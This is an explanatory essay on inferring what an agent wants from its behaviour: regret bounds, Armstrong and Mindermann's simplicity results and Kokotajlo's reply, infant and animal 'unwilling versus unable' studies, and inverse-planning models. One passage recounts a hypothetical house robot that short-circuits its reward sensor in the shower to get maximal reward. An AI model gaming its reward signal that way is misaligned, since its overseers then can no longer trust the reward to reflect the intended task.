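Suppose a helper doesn't know whether the mouse wants the cheese or wants to avoid it, and brings the cheese with probability q. If the mouse wants the cheese, its average utility is 2q − 1. The best possible is 1, so the shortfall, called regret, is 2 − 2q. If the mouse wants to avoid the cheese, the regret is 2q. The two regrets always add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more, and no helper can guarantee a regret below 1. A helper who tosses a coin has a regret of exactly 1 in both cases, which is half the maximum of 2.

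The same thing happens with any reward function and its negative. Let M be the most that any policy could earn under R, m the least, and G what the helper's policy earns. The regret is M − G under R and G − m under −R. Their sum is M − m, so the larger of the two is at least half of it. If we pick the R with the widest gap between M and m, this gives

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R),

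where Reg(π, R) is the regret of the helper's policy π under R, and π′ ranges over all the policies the helper could have followed.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved the bound in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for a robot whose reward signal may be wrong. In their example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the highest reward it has ever observed. It could ignore this and bake cakes, but for all it knows, the reward for cakes is the faulty one. Armstrong and Mindermann use the result because not knowing the reward function is like receiving it through a channel that might have changed it in any way. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a related theorem about proportional regret. In its simplest case, there are two states and only one is rewarded. An agent that doesn't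 know which one can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

The bound describes the worst case and holds only if every reward function is still possible. It doesn't measure how likely the wrong sign is, so someone with good reason to think that mice like cheese should bring the cheese.

### Whether simplicity helps

Any set of data fits many theories, and scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of their paper arguing that this preference, known as Occam's razor, does not rule out a planner that does the worst thing on purpose, even though such a planner sounds contrived.

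Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A string of a million nines has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a million random digits have high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print them. The length depends on the programming language L, so K_L(p, R) denotes the complexity of a planner p and reward function R together.

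They then construct three compatible pairs that nobody would accept as a sensible account of an agent. Two of these use the greedy planner p_g, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Both also use a reward function R_π that gives 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else.

| Pair | What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | nothing | follows the policy π regardless |
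| (p_g, R_π) | to do exactly what π does | takes the best action every time |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | not to do what π does | takes the worst action every time |

*Reducing Agents* treats the blue-minimizing robot as a mechanism without a goal, which corresponds to the pair (p_π, 0). The pair (p_g, R_π) corresponds to the definition on which an agent wants whatever it brings about. Under that definition, a mouse that always walks away from the cheese would like walking away from cheese and would never make a mistake. Under the pair (−p_g, −R_π), the same mouse would hate every step it takes.

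Each of these pairs is easy to build from any other compatible pair. To get (p_π, 0) from (p, R), a program runs p on R to obtain π, wraps π in a planner that ignores its input, and adds a reward function of zero. The other two also need only a few extra instructions. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if none of these conversions, nor the one from (p, R) to (−p, −R), ever adds more than c to the complexity. In such a language, for every compatible pair (p, R),

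K_L(p_π, 0) ≤ K_L(p, R) + c,

and similarly for the other two. This includes the simplest compatible pair, so all three degenerate pairs are within c of the minimum. That is Proposition 7.

By Proposition 8, the complexities of (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ by at most c, because converting either pair into the other adds at most c. So for any convincing account of what an agent wants and how it goes wrong, there is another with the opposite goal that is about as simple.

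Both propositions need the condition on the language. Without it, someone could invent a language in which the program "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable, and they accept any value of c that seems intuitively low enough. This matters little for Proposition 8, since any language people actually use can reverse a sign in a few characters.

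Two programs whose lengths are within c of each other can still differ in probability. A common way of turning simplicity into probability halves a program's weight for each extra bit, so even a few characters can matter a lot. But for the mouse at 0.2, the difference in length depends on the language and not on the mouse. In a language whose built-in choice rule favours high numbers, the avoider needs one minus sign (cheese is worth −1) and the seeker that chooses badly also needs one (β is −log 2), so they tie. If the built-in rule favours low numbers, as it would for an engineer who minimises a loss function, the avoider needs two minus signs and the seeker that chooses badly needs none, so simplicity favours the seeker.

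Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. An appendix to the paper adds a penalty for running time. The penalty has no effect on (p_π, 0), which runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy planner in (p_g, R_π) is slower because it has to check every action, but the pair survives if the planner may read the reward function's source code and take a shortcut. The negated pair should then survive too, since reversing two signs takes almost no time. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because one of them is trivial in each degenerate pair. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not others that divide the policy more evenly between planner and reward.

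### What the paper proves and what it argues

Theorem 1 and the equivalence of the negated pair hold unconditionally, and Propositions 7 and 8 hold in any c-reasonable language. But these results don't show that Occam's razor would choose a degenerate pair over the true one. That would require the true pair to be noticeably more complex than the minimum, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture (Conjecture 9). They write of a "reasonable" pair rather than a "true" one, meaning a pair that matches human judgements of rationality, and they say that a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably solve the whole problem.

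One of three arguments for the conjecture is that a reasonable pair has to contain a great deal of detail about human error. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what these people want has to specify how much of each price was a mistake.

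Which pair is reasonable also depends on choices that the behaviour doesn't determine. Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways, and the order of questions in a survey can change what people say about their own values. People have thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for inferring preferences from behaviour.

### Kokotajlo's reply

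The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that these arguments would also count against Occam's razor in physics. Suppose physicists had a record E of everything that ever happens and wanted to explain it with laws L and initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. They could say that the universe began with nothing and that the law is "E happens", or they could make E the initial conditions and have a law that does nothing. Like the degenerate pairs, both explanations are at most slightly more complex than the simplest one. The real laws are complicated and contain more information than the record, and physicists have been looking for them for a long time. Yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

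Kokotajlo suggests that the true pair may be the simplest way of generating the policy. The pair (p_π, 0) has to contain π. If the shortest way to write π is to apply the agent's real planner to its real reward function, then (p_π, 0) contains the true pair plus some wrapping, and is slightly longer. Proposition 7 is compatible with this, since it puts the degenerate pairs near the minimum complexity but not at it. Human biases may be very complicated, but a policy produced by those biases is complicated too. Kokotajlo claims only that the paper hasn't ruled this suggestion out, and doesn't believe it is true.

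Armstrong answered that the true pair determines how large the agent's mistakes are in every situation, and that the policy alone doesn't. So a program for the true pair must be at least as long as the shortest program that outputs both the policy and the mistakes. Kokotajlo thought this begged the question, because if the shortest program for the policy already computes the true pair, it needs almost no extra code to output the mistakes. Armstrong agreed that the shortest program might work this way, but nobody has found a simple way to get the mistakes from the policy, and he took that as evidence that it doesn't.

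Kokotajlo seems to be right about Conjecture 9. The paper's arguments show that a reasonable pair is complex, but they would have to show that it is more complex than the policy requires. The failure to find a simple procedure is weak evidence, since nobody has found a short program for a human policy in any other way either.

Armstrong's other answer was that (−p, −R) stays about as simple as (p, R), whatever happens to the degenerate pairs. Kokotajlo objected that this would also count against Occam's razor everywhere, because reversing two parts of any theory so that the changes cancel gives a rival of about the same complexity. That is true, but the choice between the two theories usually doesn't matter. If physicists reversed the sign of every electric charge and every electromagnetic field, their predictions about how things move would stay the same, and calling electrons positive would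 harm nobody. A helper who models a mouse as (−p, −R) instead of (p, R) also predicts its every move correctly, but then brings it cheese when it wants to avoid cheese. Physicists can treat the sign as a convention because they mostly want the predictions, while the helper needs the reward function itself.

The reply therefore bears on Conjecture 9 but does not affect Theorem 1, the regret bound, or Propositions 7 and 8. If Kokotajlo's suggestion were exactly true, a search for the shortest program would find the right sign, but the program for the correct pair would be shorter than the one for the negated pair by at most c. With a difference that small, the result could depend on whether the programming language's designer preferred to maximise or to minimise.

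### Normative assumptions

People often agree about what others want. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that didn't come from observation. They call these normative assumptions. These may be about which reward functions are likely (most people would rather not be in pain) or what counts as roughly rational behaviour (people who can see a hole tend not to walk into it). Armstrong and Mindermann compare the situation to Hume's point that no statement of what ought to be follows from statements of what is.

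Asking the agent what it wants doesn't remove the need for an assumption. A patient whose pill bottle is still full may tell her doctor that she meant to take the tablets and kept forgetting. But her answer is also behaviour, so it is already part of the policy the doctor is trying to interpret. To treat it as evidence of what she wants, he has to assume that she knows what she wants and is trying to tell him. That is usually a good assumption, though a patient who had deliberately skipped the tablets might say the same thing to avoid an argument.

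Normative assumptions can be matters of degree. Suppose an observer thinks that 95% of mice like cheese and, independently, that 99% have a positive β, and takes β to be either log 2 or −log 2. The observer then finds that a mouse approaches the cheese with probability 0.2. Either the mouse wants to avoid cheese and has a positive β, which has a prior probability of 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495, or it likes cheese and has a negative β, which has a prior probability of 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. Both explanations predict the behaviour equally well, so the probability that the mouse wants to avoid cheese is 0.0495/0.059, or about 84%. More runs won't change this probability, because the behaviour rules out only the mice that approach with probability 0.8, and the relative probability of the two remaining explanations depends entirely on the observer's initial assumptions.

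To fix the sign outright, it is enough to assume that the agent does better than chance by its own reward function. For the mouse, this means that β is positive. More generally, write V_R(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns under R, and u for the policy of acting at random. If V_R(π) > V_R(u), then

V_−R(π) = −V_R(π) < −V_R(u) = V_−R(u).

So unless the policy scores exactly at chance level, exactly one of (p, R) and (−p, −R) passes the test, and the assumption rules out the other. The assumption settles a single yes-or-no question, and no smaller one could distinguish two pairs that fit the behaviour equally well.

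This assumption does little else. It excludes the agent that hates everything it does and the one that wants nothing, which can only tie with chance. But (p_g, R_π) passes with a perfect score, so we could still say that the mouse wants whatever it does. A comment on Armstrong's post *reward learning summary* proposes a stronger assumption, in which we score each planner by its average performance across randomly chosen reward functions and treat high-scoring planners as more likely. If every reward function is as likely as its negative, the score of −p is the negative of p's, so this assumption also favours one sign. But a perfect planner scores highest, which again pushes us towards concluding that the agent never makes mistakes.

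Another way to fix the sign is to assume one uncontroversial preference, such as that mice dislike electric shocks. If a mouse moves away from shocks 80% of the time, we can infer that its β is positive. If it also moves away from cheese 80% of the time, we can infer that it dislikes cheese. This also assumes that the mouse chooses equally well in both cases. Researchers who model particular biases make more detailed assumptions of this kind.

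A mouse with a crossed nose violates both assumptions. It feels shocks normally and avoids them, so we can't infer from its good record with shocks how it chooses when it has to follow a smell. With the cheese, it does worse than chance by its own reward function. An observer who relies on either assumption will conclude that the mouse hates cheese, and a helper acting on that conclusion will keep taking the cheese away.

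## How infants and apes tell unwilling from unable

People judge every day whether someone failed to do something or did not want to do it, and they mostly agree. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, people must bring their own normative assumptions to these judgments. Experiments with infants and animals help to show what those assumptions are, because experimenters can vary one sign of failure at a time and see which subjects respond to it.

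### A toy that never arrives

Behne, Carpenter, Call and Tomasello published the best-known of these experiments in 2005. An adult handed toys to an infant, but occasionally the infant did not get one. Sometimes the adult was unwilling to hand it over, and teased the infant with it or played with it herself. At other times she was willing but unable, such as when she tried to pass the toy and clumsily dropped it. Infants ended up without the toy in both cases, so the outcome could not explain any difference in their reactions.

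The experimenters measured impatience by how much the infants reached for the toy and looked away from the adult. They tested infants of 6, 9, 12 and 18 months. From 9 months on, the infants were more impatient with the unwilling adult than with the unable one. The 6-month-olds showed no such difference. However, Marsh and colleagues (2010) later reported that both 6- and 9-month-olds could tell the two goals apart, even when the adult's actions were similar.

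Teasing an infant with a toy looks different from dropping it, so the infant might respond to the adult's hand jerking back without any idea of what she wants. Legrain, Destrebecqz and Gevers (2012) tried to remove this difference by giving the adult a gutter down which the toy could roll to the infant. When the adult sat still in both conditions, 13-month-olds behaved the same whether she was unwilling or unable. In a second experiment, she performed an action directed at the gutter in both conditions. The infants then looked away more often and for longer when she was unwilling, and looked at her more when she was unable. Legrain and colleagues conclude that infants of this age can infer an intention, provided the adult shows it in an action.

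### Chimpanzees, monkeys and dogs

Call, Hare and colleagues (2004) had already run the experiment with chimpanzees in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*. The experimenter normally passed fruit through a hole in a clear panel. In some trials the experimenter teased the chimpanzee by offering the fruit and pulling it back. In others the fruit slipped from the experimenter's hand, or the hole was too small for it. Without any training, the chimpanzees did more to get the food, and left sooner, when the experimenter was unwilling rather than unable to give it.

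Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023), in *Unwilling or unable?*, report that the 12 chimpanzees begged and protested more at teasing than at a blocked hole, but not significantly more than at clumsiness. They left faster after teasing than after clumsiness, but not significantly faster than when the hole was blocked. So neither measure separated the unwilling experimenter from both unable ones.

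Researchers have since found that six capuchin monkeys, 21 horses and three grey parrots reacted differently to unwilling and unable experimenters. Canteloup and Meunier (2017), in *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*, tested 15 Tonkean macaques with a raisin. An unwilling experimenter moved it back and forth in front of an open hole, and an unable one made the same movements but hit a shutter covering the hole. The macaques spent 35% of the time trying to grab the raisin with the unwilling experimenter and 14% with the unable one. They made more begging gestures to the unable one (2.4 per trial, compared with 1.6).

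The original paper also claimed that the macaques threatened the unwilling experimenter more and showed more frustration with the unable one. Canteloup and Meunier (2019) withdrew both claims in *Correction* because they rested on faulty statistics. Only four of the 15 macaques had made any threats. The results for grabbing and begging held up, but they have a simple explanation. It makes sense to grab at a raisin behind an open hole and not at one behind a shutter, whatever the person holding it wants.

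The most detailed results come from dogs. Völter and colleagues tested 48 pet dogs, each in four trials of teasing, four of clumsy dropping and four with the holes blocked. Each trial lasted 30 seconds, and the experimenter stayed silent and kept a neutral face. The dogs stayed nearer to her and looked away less often when she was clumsy than when she teased them. They also sat or lay down less in the clumsy trials. Sitting or lying down would have moved their heads away from where the food usually came.

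In an earlier experiment, *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action* (2021), 51 dogs could walk round the barrier, and they did so sooner when the experimenter was unable to give them the food than when she was unwilling. But she said "ha-ha!" when teasing them and "oops!" when dropping the food, so the dogs may have been responding to her voice.

Infants, chimpanzees and macaques all respond differently to unwilling and unable people, but not in the same way. Infants looked away more when the adult was unwilling, while macaques looked away more when the experimenter was unable (47% of the time, compared with 32% when she was unwilling). Chimpanzees begged more from an unwilling person than from one whose way was blocked, while macaques begged less from the unwilling person. One can explain each of these reactions afterwards, but it is hard to say in advance which would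 show that an animal had understood the experimenter's goal.

### Acts that infants have only seen fail

Andrew Meltzoff avoided this difficulty in 1995 by letting 18-month-olds show what they took the goal to be. They watched an adult try to do something with a toy and fail. For example, the adult pulled at the two ends of a small dumbbell that could come apart in the middle, but his hand slipped off, so the infants never saw it come apart. When they were given the dumbbell, they tended to pull it apart. They completed such acts about as often as infants who had seen the adult succeed, and far more often than infants in control groups, who had seen neither the attempt nor the success.

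Meltzoff then had a mechanical device trace the same movements as the hands. Infants who watched the device did not complete the act. The dumbbell's shape and the path of the movement were therefore not enough to suggest pulling it apart, and the infants seem to have needed to see a person trying to do it.

Canteloup and Meunier describe another experiment, in which 14-month-olds saw an adult turn on a light with her forehead. When her hands had been free, 69% of the infants later used their own heads, compared with 21% when her hands had been occupied. An adult with free hands has presumably chosen to use her head, while one whose hands are occupied may have no other way. The infants behaved as though they had worked out what else she could have done, which an observer also has to do to tell a refusal from a failure.

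### Movements or goals

Learning from past outcomes can explain much of the animal evidence without assuming that the animals know anything about what people want. A dog often gets to eat food that someone drops, but usually doesn't get food that someone snatches away. A dog that has learned this will wait for a clumsy person and give up on a teasing one. Völter and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and some of their results fit it rather well.

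The dogs spent more time away from the blocked experimenter than from the teasing one, and looked away more often. If they were distinguishing willing people from unwilling ones, they should have treated the blocked experimenter like the clumsy one. Only sitting and lying down followed the expected pattern, as the dogs did this more with the teasing experimenter than with either the blocked or the clumsy one.

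In a second experiment, with 48 other dogs, one person did all the teasing and another did all the dropping. Afterwards the dogs could approach either person, and could choose between two bowls while each person pointed at one. They went first to the clumsy person 47% of the time and chose her bowl 46% of the time, neither significantly different from chance. Dogs that had concluded she was keen to feed them might have preferred her. But both people had also given the dogs plenty of sausage between the test trials, which may have made the two people equally appealing.

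A dog that shows no preference may not have understood the experimenters, or it may have understood them and not cared. Yamamoto (2021), in *"Unwilling" versus "Unable"*, raises the same problem for apes. Wild bonobos almost never use tools to get food, which could suggest that they can't, but captive bonobos use many kinds of tool without intensive training. Chimpanzees could pick out the right tool for a partner who needed one, but mostly handed it over only when the partner asked. A researcher who concludes that an animal can't do something because it doesn't do it is assuming that the animal wanted to.

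Matching the movements more closely cannot show whether subjects understand goals or only respond to visible differences. Some visible difference must remain, because no observer could tell the unwilling adult from the unable one if they looked exactly alike, however well it understood goals. A sceptic can always say that the subjects responded to that difference. A better test is whether they respond in one way to many different-looking cases of unwillingness and in another way to many different-looking cases of inability. The dogs did poorly on this test, except in how much they sat down.

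Other evidence suggests that infants and monkeys respond to goals. Capuchins distinguished between unwilling and unable people but not between inanimate rods that did the same things. Meltzoff's infants did something they had not seen, so they weren't just copying a movement, and they ignored the machine. The infants in the gutter study distinguished between two adults who were both acting on the gutter.

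Related tasks have given mixed results. In one, an experimenter put a marker on one box deliberately and dropped it on another by accident, and children, chimpanzees and orangutans chose the deliberately marked box. Other researchers got negative results with chimpanzees, and later with Tonkean macaques and capuchins. Ganglmayer (2019) studied where infants look before a reach is complete. In five experiments with 144 infants aged 12 months, and a further study that included 11-month-olds, infants expected a hand to follow its old path rather than go to its old goal. One of the experiments, a direct replication of a 2012 study by Cannon and Woodward, failed to reproduce the original result.

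So it seems likely that infants in their second year see goals behind some failures. Whether dogs and monkeys do is an open question. Learned associations may be enough to explain their behavior, and may also be all a dog needs. Someone who wants to give food but drops it will probably try again, so a dog that correctly predicts whether another piece of sausage is coming will behave sensibly whether or not it has any notion of willingness.

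### Wanting the ball or avoiding the bear

A person who teases still has a goal, which is to keep the toy. Recognizing that someone wants to avoid a thing may be harder. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) tested this in *Infants' representations of others' goals* by modifying a standard experiment by Amanda Woodward.

In Woodward's experiment, infants watch a hand repeatedly reach for one of two objects, say a ball rather than a bear, until they lose interest. The experimenter then swaps the objects. If the hand goes to the ball in its new place, the infants stay bored. If it goes to the old place and takes the bear, they look for longer, which psychologists treat as a sign that they expected something else. The infants may have thought that the hand wanted the ball, which is the usual conclusion, or that it was avoiding the bear.

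With only a ball and a bear on the stage, wanting the ball and avoiding the bear are the same preference, as they were for the mouse with two outcomes. Adding a third object, such as a shoe brush, separates them. Given the ball and the shoe brush, a person who wants the ball reaches for it, while a person who only wants to avoid the bear may reach for either.

Feiman and colleagues therefore kept one object on the stage and put a new one beside it on every trial. The hand always picked up and shook the object that stayed in the approach condition, and always picked up the new one in the avoidance condition. Once an infant's looking had fallen to less than half its starting level, or after 14 trials, the hand broke the pattern, followed it, broke it again and followed it again. Each group had 16 infants.

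| What the infants had seen | Age | Looked longer when the pattern broke | Average extra looking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| the hand always takes the same object | 7 months | 14 of 16 | 6.2 seconds |
| the hand never takes that object | 7 months | 4 of 16 | −3.5 seconds |
| the hand never takes that object | 14 months | 9 of 16 | −0.3 seconds |
| that object never moves, and the others move by themselves | 7 months | 14 of 16 | 9.5 seconds |

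Infants in the approach condition expected the hand to keep taking the same object, but those in the avoidance condition did not expect it to keep leaving that object alone. This is surprising because the evidence was equally strong in both conditions. On this stage, unlike in the room of 100 squares, a hand choosing at random would take the fixed object half the time. The chance of it taking that object ten times in a row was therefore about one in a thousand, the same as the chance of it leaving the object ten times in a row.

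Four out of 16 is also significantly fewer than chance, as if the infants had expected the hand to pick up the object it had always left. The order of the trials probably explains this. The break in the pattern always came first, so the infants had just seen the hand take, say, the ball when it went back to taking something new. They may have decided that it wanted the ball, and then been surprised when it left the ball behind. When Feiman and colleagues compared each break with the trial before it, the 7-month-olds showed no overall difference. The safer conclusion is that they had no expectation about which object the hand would take.

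The 14-month-olds did no better, although infants of that age have better memories and understand more about other people's goals. With only 16 infants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Only nine of them had met the set criterion for losing interest before the test began, but the last group in the table also had only nine who met it, and that group's result was clear.

Infants might ignore an object that never moves, or take it for part of the stage. To test these explanations, Feiman and colleagues removed the hand and lifted the objects on thin wires that the infants could not see. Seven-month-olds then looked longer when the object that had always stayed put finally rose, which rules out both explanations. The infants could notice that nothing ever happened to an object, but they did not treat this as evidence about a hand's goals.

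Approach is easier to interpret than avoidance because a person at any moment is doing one or two things and not doing thousands of others, and an observer can't work out whether each omission is deliberate. Someone who reaches for a ball nearly always wants the ball, but she usually has no intention either way about the bear. Feiman and colleagues suggest that infants may attend mainly to approaches as evidence, or may readily infer that a person likes something but not that she dislikes it. Infants may also lack a general concept of "not", which children don't express in speech until about age two at the earliest.

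Adults had no trouble. Sixteen of them watched videos of the two conditions, and all of them correctly predicted what the hand would do next. Of the eight who saw the avoidance version, six explained their predictions with words like "not" or "never", and two described the hand as avoiding the object. (A hand that liked new things would have behaved in the same way. But a reach for the old object would have broken that pattern too, and the infants were not surprised by it.)

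These infants might still recognise avoidance with more evidence. Feiman and colleagues mention a look of dislike, or a hand that hovers over the object each time before moving on. Either cue would show that the person had considered the object, while simply not reaching for it doesn't.

### What the cues take for granted

Each cue in these experiments is evidence of what the person wanted only if the observer assumes something about how people work.

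| Cue | What an observer concludes | What the observer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| effort, such as pushing food against a closed panel | she wants to get it through | people don't work for what they don't want |
| repeated attempts | the earlier ones fell short of her goal | she isn't repeating the movement for its own sake |
| gaze at a toy | she is interested in getting the toy | people look at what they want more than at what worries them |
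| emotion, such as saying "Whoops!" | the result was a mistake | she is sincere and knows what she wanted |
| correction after a slip | she wanted what the slip prevented | she is better at repairing mistakes than at avoiding them |

Infants begin to use some of these cues by 12 months, when they treat another person's gaze as directed at an object. Between 14 and 18 months, they copy an adult's action more often when she follows it with "There!" than with "Whoops!". By 18 months, they give a person the food she seemed to like, even when they prefer the other food themselves.

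No single cue is necessary. The dogs distinguished teasing from clumsiness although the experimenter showed no emotion, and they could not have relied on repetition alone because she offered the food repeatedly in both conditions. The attempts differed in how they ended. She pulled the food away when she was teasing, but when she was clumsy she dropped it, picked it up and tried again. She also fed the dogs before the test trials and twice after each one, so they had reason to expect that she would give them food if she could.

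Correction is perhaps the most useful cue for the mouse in the corridor. The avoider and the seeker that chooses badly reach the empty end equally often, but they may differ in how often they then turn round. A cheese-seeker with a crossed nose may find its way badly but still see clearly that there is no cheese at the empty end. If β = log 2 for this second choice, the seeker turns round with probability 0.8, and an avoider with the same β does so with probability 0.2. Each time a mouse turns round, the odds that it is a seeker are multiplied by 4, so five such turns in a row multiply them by 1,024.

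But if the seeker's β is also −log 2 for the second choice, it too turns around with probability 0.2, and watching for longer doesn't help. The cue works only if whatever disrupts the mouse's aim doesn't also disrupt its corrections. That is a fair assumption for many agents, but not for the patient with cerebellar damage, because the patient's corrections spill the water.

People can fake all of these cues, and the experimenter did so here. *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action* separates prior intentions, which are plans, from the intentions that guide an action as it happens. The experimenter planned to withhold the sausage in every test trial, whether she teased the dog, dropped the food or pushed it against the panel. In the blocked condition, she had covered the holes herself while the dog was walking away. A dog that waited patiently when she dropped the sausage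 was wrong about her, though it would have been right about most people who drop one.

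## Inferring goals with a model of how the agent fails

A program can infer whether an agent tried and failed or refused if its designer specifies how an agent with each possible goal would act, including the mistakes it would make. The program compares these descriptions with what the agent did and finds the goal that best explains it. Researchers call this inverse planning because it reverses planning, which derives actions from a goal.

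Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, set it out as an application of Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) · P(goal | environment).

The observer starts with a prior probability for each goal, set before the agent moves. For each goal, a planner, usually a flawed one, gives the probability of every action by an agent with that goal. The observer multiplies the probabilities of the actions the agent took to get the goal's likelihood, P(actions | goal, environment). The observer then multiplies each goal's likelihood by its prior and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior probability of each goal given the agent's actions.

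### Ten runs of the mouse

Suppose a mouse has moved away from the cheese in 7 of 10 runs, and an observer considers four kinds of mouse. For the kind that avoids cheese, the likelihood of three moves towards it and seven away is 0.2³ × 0.8⁷, or about 0.0017. The table gives the posterior for two observers. One starts with equal priors. The other starts out believing that 90% of mice want cheese and smell it correctly, 4% avoid it, 5% don't care, and 1% want it but have a crossed nose.

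| The mouse | Probability of moving towards the cheese | Likelihood of the ten runs | Posterior from equal priors | Posterior from unequal priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wants the cheese, noisy | 0.8 | 0.0000066 | 0.2% | 4.3% |
| avoids the cheese | 0.2 | 0.0017 | 38.7% | 48.4% |
| does not care | 0.5 | 0.0010 | 22.5% | 35.2% |
| wants the cheese, smells it on the wrong side | 0.2 | 0.0017 | 38.7% | 12.1% |

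Noise is a very poor explanation of these runs. A move away from the cheese is four times as likely from the avoider as from the noisy seeker, and a move towards it is a quarter as likely. The mouse moved away seven times and towards the cheese three times, a difference of four, so the runs favour avoidance over noisy wanting by 4⁴, or 256 to 1. They favour avoidance over indifference by only about 1.7 to 1, because a mouse moving at random would quite often move away in seven runs out of ten. If the mouse had moved away in 70 runs out of 100, the odds against indifference would rise to about 224 to 1.

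More data of the same kind would not distinguish the avoider from the mouse with the crossed nose, because they are a negated pair. Each observer's odds between the two would stay at their prior values, which are even for one observer and 4 to 1 for the other. Only a different kind of test, such as letting the mouse see the cheese, could change those odds.

### Aliens in a maze

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. In each of two experiments, 16 people watched dots move through a maze of 17 by 9 squares with three places marked A, B and C. The experimenters told them that the dots were aliens with goals and asked them to rate how likely each goal was. In the model, each step before the alien reaches its goal carries a penalty, so the alien tends to take the shortest path, and β sets how reliably it does so.

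Some of the mazes had a wall with a gap in it. An alien heading for B would have gone straight through the gap, so when an alien went round the wall instead, people thought B was less likely to be its goal. If the wall had no gap, the same path did not count against B. People were evidently comparing the path with others the alien could have taken.

Some aliens took paths that weren't efficient for any of the goals. Baker and colleagues compared several explanations of such paths by correlating each one's predictions with people's ratings. In the second experiment, people saw the whole path and then judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point.

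| Explanation of an odd path | Correlation in the first experiment | Correlation in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| the alien is noisy | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| it may also have changed its goal | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| it may also have gone somewhere else on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| its goal is probably whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The model that could explain deviations only as noise did worst in both experiments. In the first, fitting the ratings required a β of 0.5, which implies much more erratic aliens than the 2.0 for the model in which goals could change. The second experiment may have been a somewhat unfair test, because a model with one fixed goal has to give the same answer for every point on a path, while people's answers varied. It is a little disappointing that a rule based only on the last move did nearly as well as the best model.

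Every goal on the list was a place to reach, so the observers never had to consider that an alien might be avoiding C. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, applied inverse planning to a pair of opposite goals. One agent tries to get up a hill or open a box, and the program infers whether a second agent is helping or hindering. This inference relies on the assumption that the second agent is fairly good at whatever it is trying to do, so the program would classify someone who tries to help but keeps knocking the climber down as a hinderer.

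### Temptation and false belief

Many human failures tend to go the same way every time, so Boltzmann noise describes them poorly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that assumes the person chooses roughly what they want may predict the smoking very well and still get their values wrong.

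Their model of agents that give in to temptation uses hyperbolic discounting, in which an agent divides the value of something d steps away by 1 + kd. Suppose k is 1, a donut is worth 4 to Alice, and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 8. When she sets out, the donut shop is five steps away and the café, on the same street, is seven. The donut is then worth 4/6, or about 0.67, and the meal 8/8, or 1, so she heads for the café. When she reaches the door of the donut shop, the donut is worth 4 and the meal, still two steps away, is worth only about 2.7, so she goes in.

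Evans and colleagues call Alice a naive agent because she doesn't foresee her own weakness. In their maze, she sets off along the shortest path to the café but ends up in a donut shop, after passing up a nearer branch of the same chain. If she had wanted a donut all along, she would have gone to the nearer one. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, meaning that she predicts her own weakness, so she takes a longer route that doesn't pass the shop.

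Evans and colleagues gave their program three episodes in which the same agent went to the donut shop twice and took the long way to the café once. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A version that didn't model temptation inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café trip as noise. Of 50 people shown the same episodes, 54% thought the agent preferred the café. A majority that small could easily be chance, but if people had only counted visits, nearly all of them should have answered donuts.

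In another experiment, 120 people who had already seen the agent go to the café twice rated explanations of a new episode. The explanation they rated highest was giving in to temptation for Alice's path and avoiding temptation for Beth's.

The long route has a different explanation if it passes a closed noodle shop. Beth may have wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café. If the program assumes she probably thought the shop was open, her path is most plausible when she values noodles highly. If she knew it was closed, the path is not evidence about whether she wanted noodles. So inferring what she wanted depends on what she believed, which the observer may also have to infer from the same few steps. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's model of the world as only partly identifiable from its behaviour, and looks for the set of actions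 the agent might take next instead of a single prediction.

The model also relies on the normative assumption that the undiscounted values are what Alice really wants and that her change of mind at the door is a bias. Someone could argue instead that Alice knows best what she wants when she is at the door. Beth's behavior is better evidence for the assumption, because a person who was content to eat donuts would not walk further to avoid them.

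A flaw can even make an agent's preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), an agent chooses between two rewards near a hole. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward it prefers, so an observer learns nothing about its preference. An optimistic agent takes the risk and goes for the larger reward, so its direction shows which reward is larger. The observer must know that the agent is optimistic to make this inference.

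### Plans that stop too soon

Planning takes effort, and an agent may fail because it stopped too early. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) wanted machines that understand how people fail to reach their goals and do "not take that as evidence that those goals were never desired."

The model agent searches for a plan by exploring possible future states, but only up to a randomly chosen number of them. When it reaches that limit, it carries out a partial plan that leads to the most promising state it has found, then plans again from there. A separate program infers the agent's goal by tracking many guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. As the agent moves, the program extends these guesses, gives more weight to those that predicted the move and drops those that didn't.

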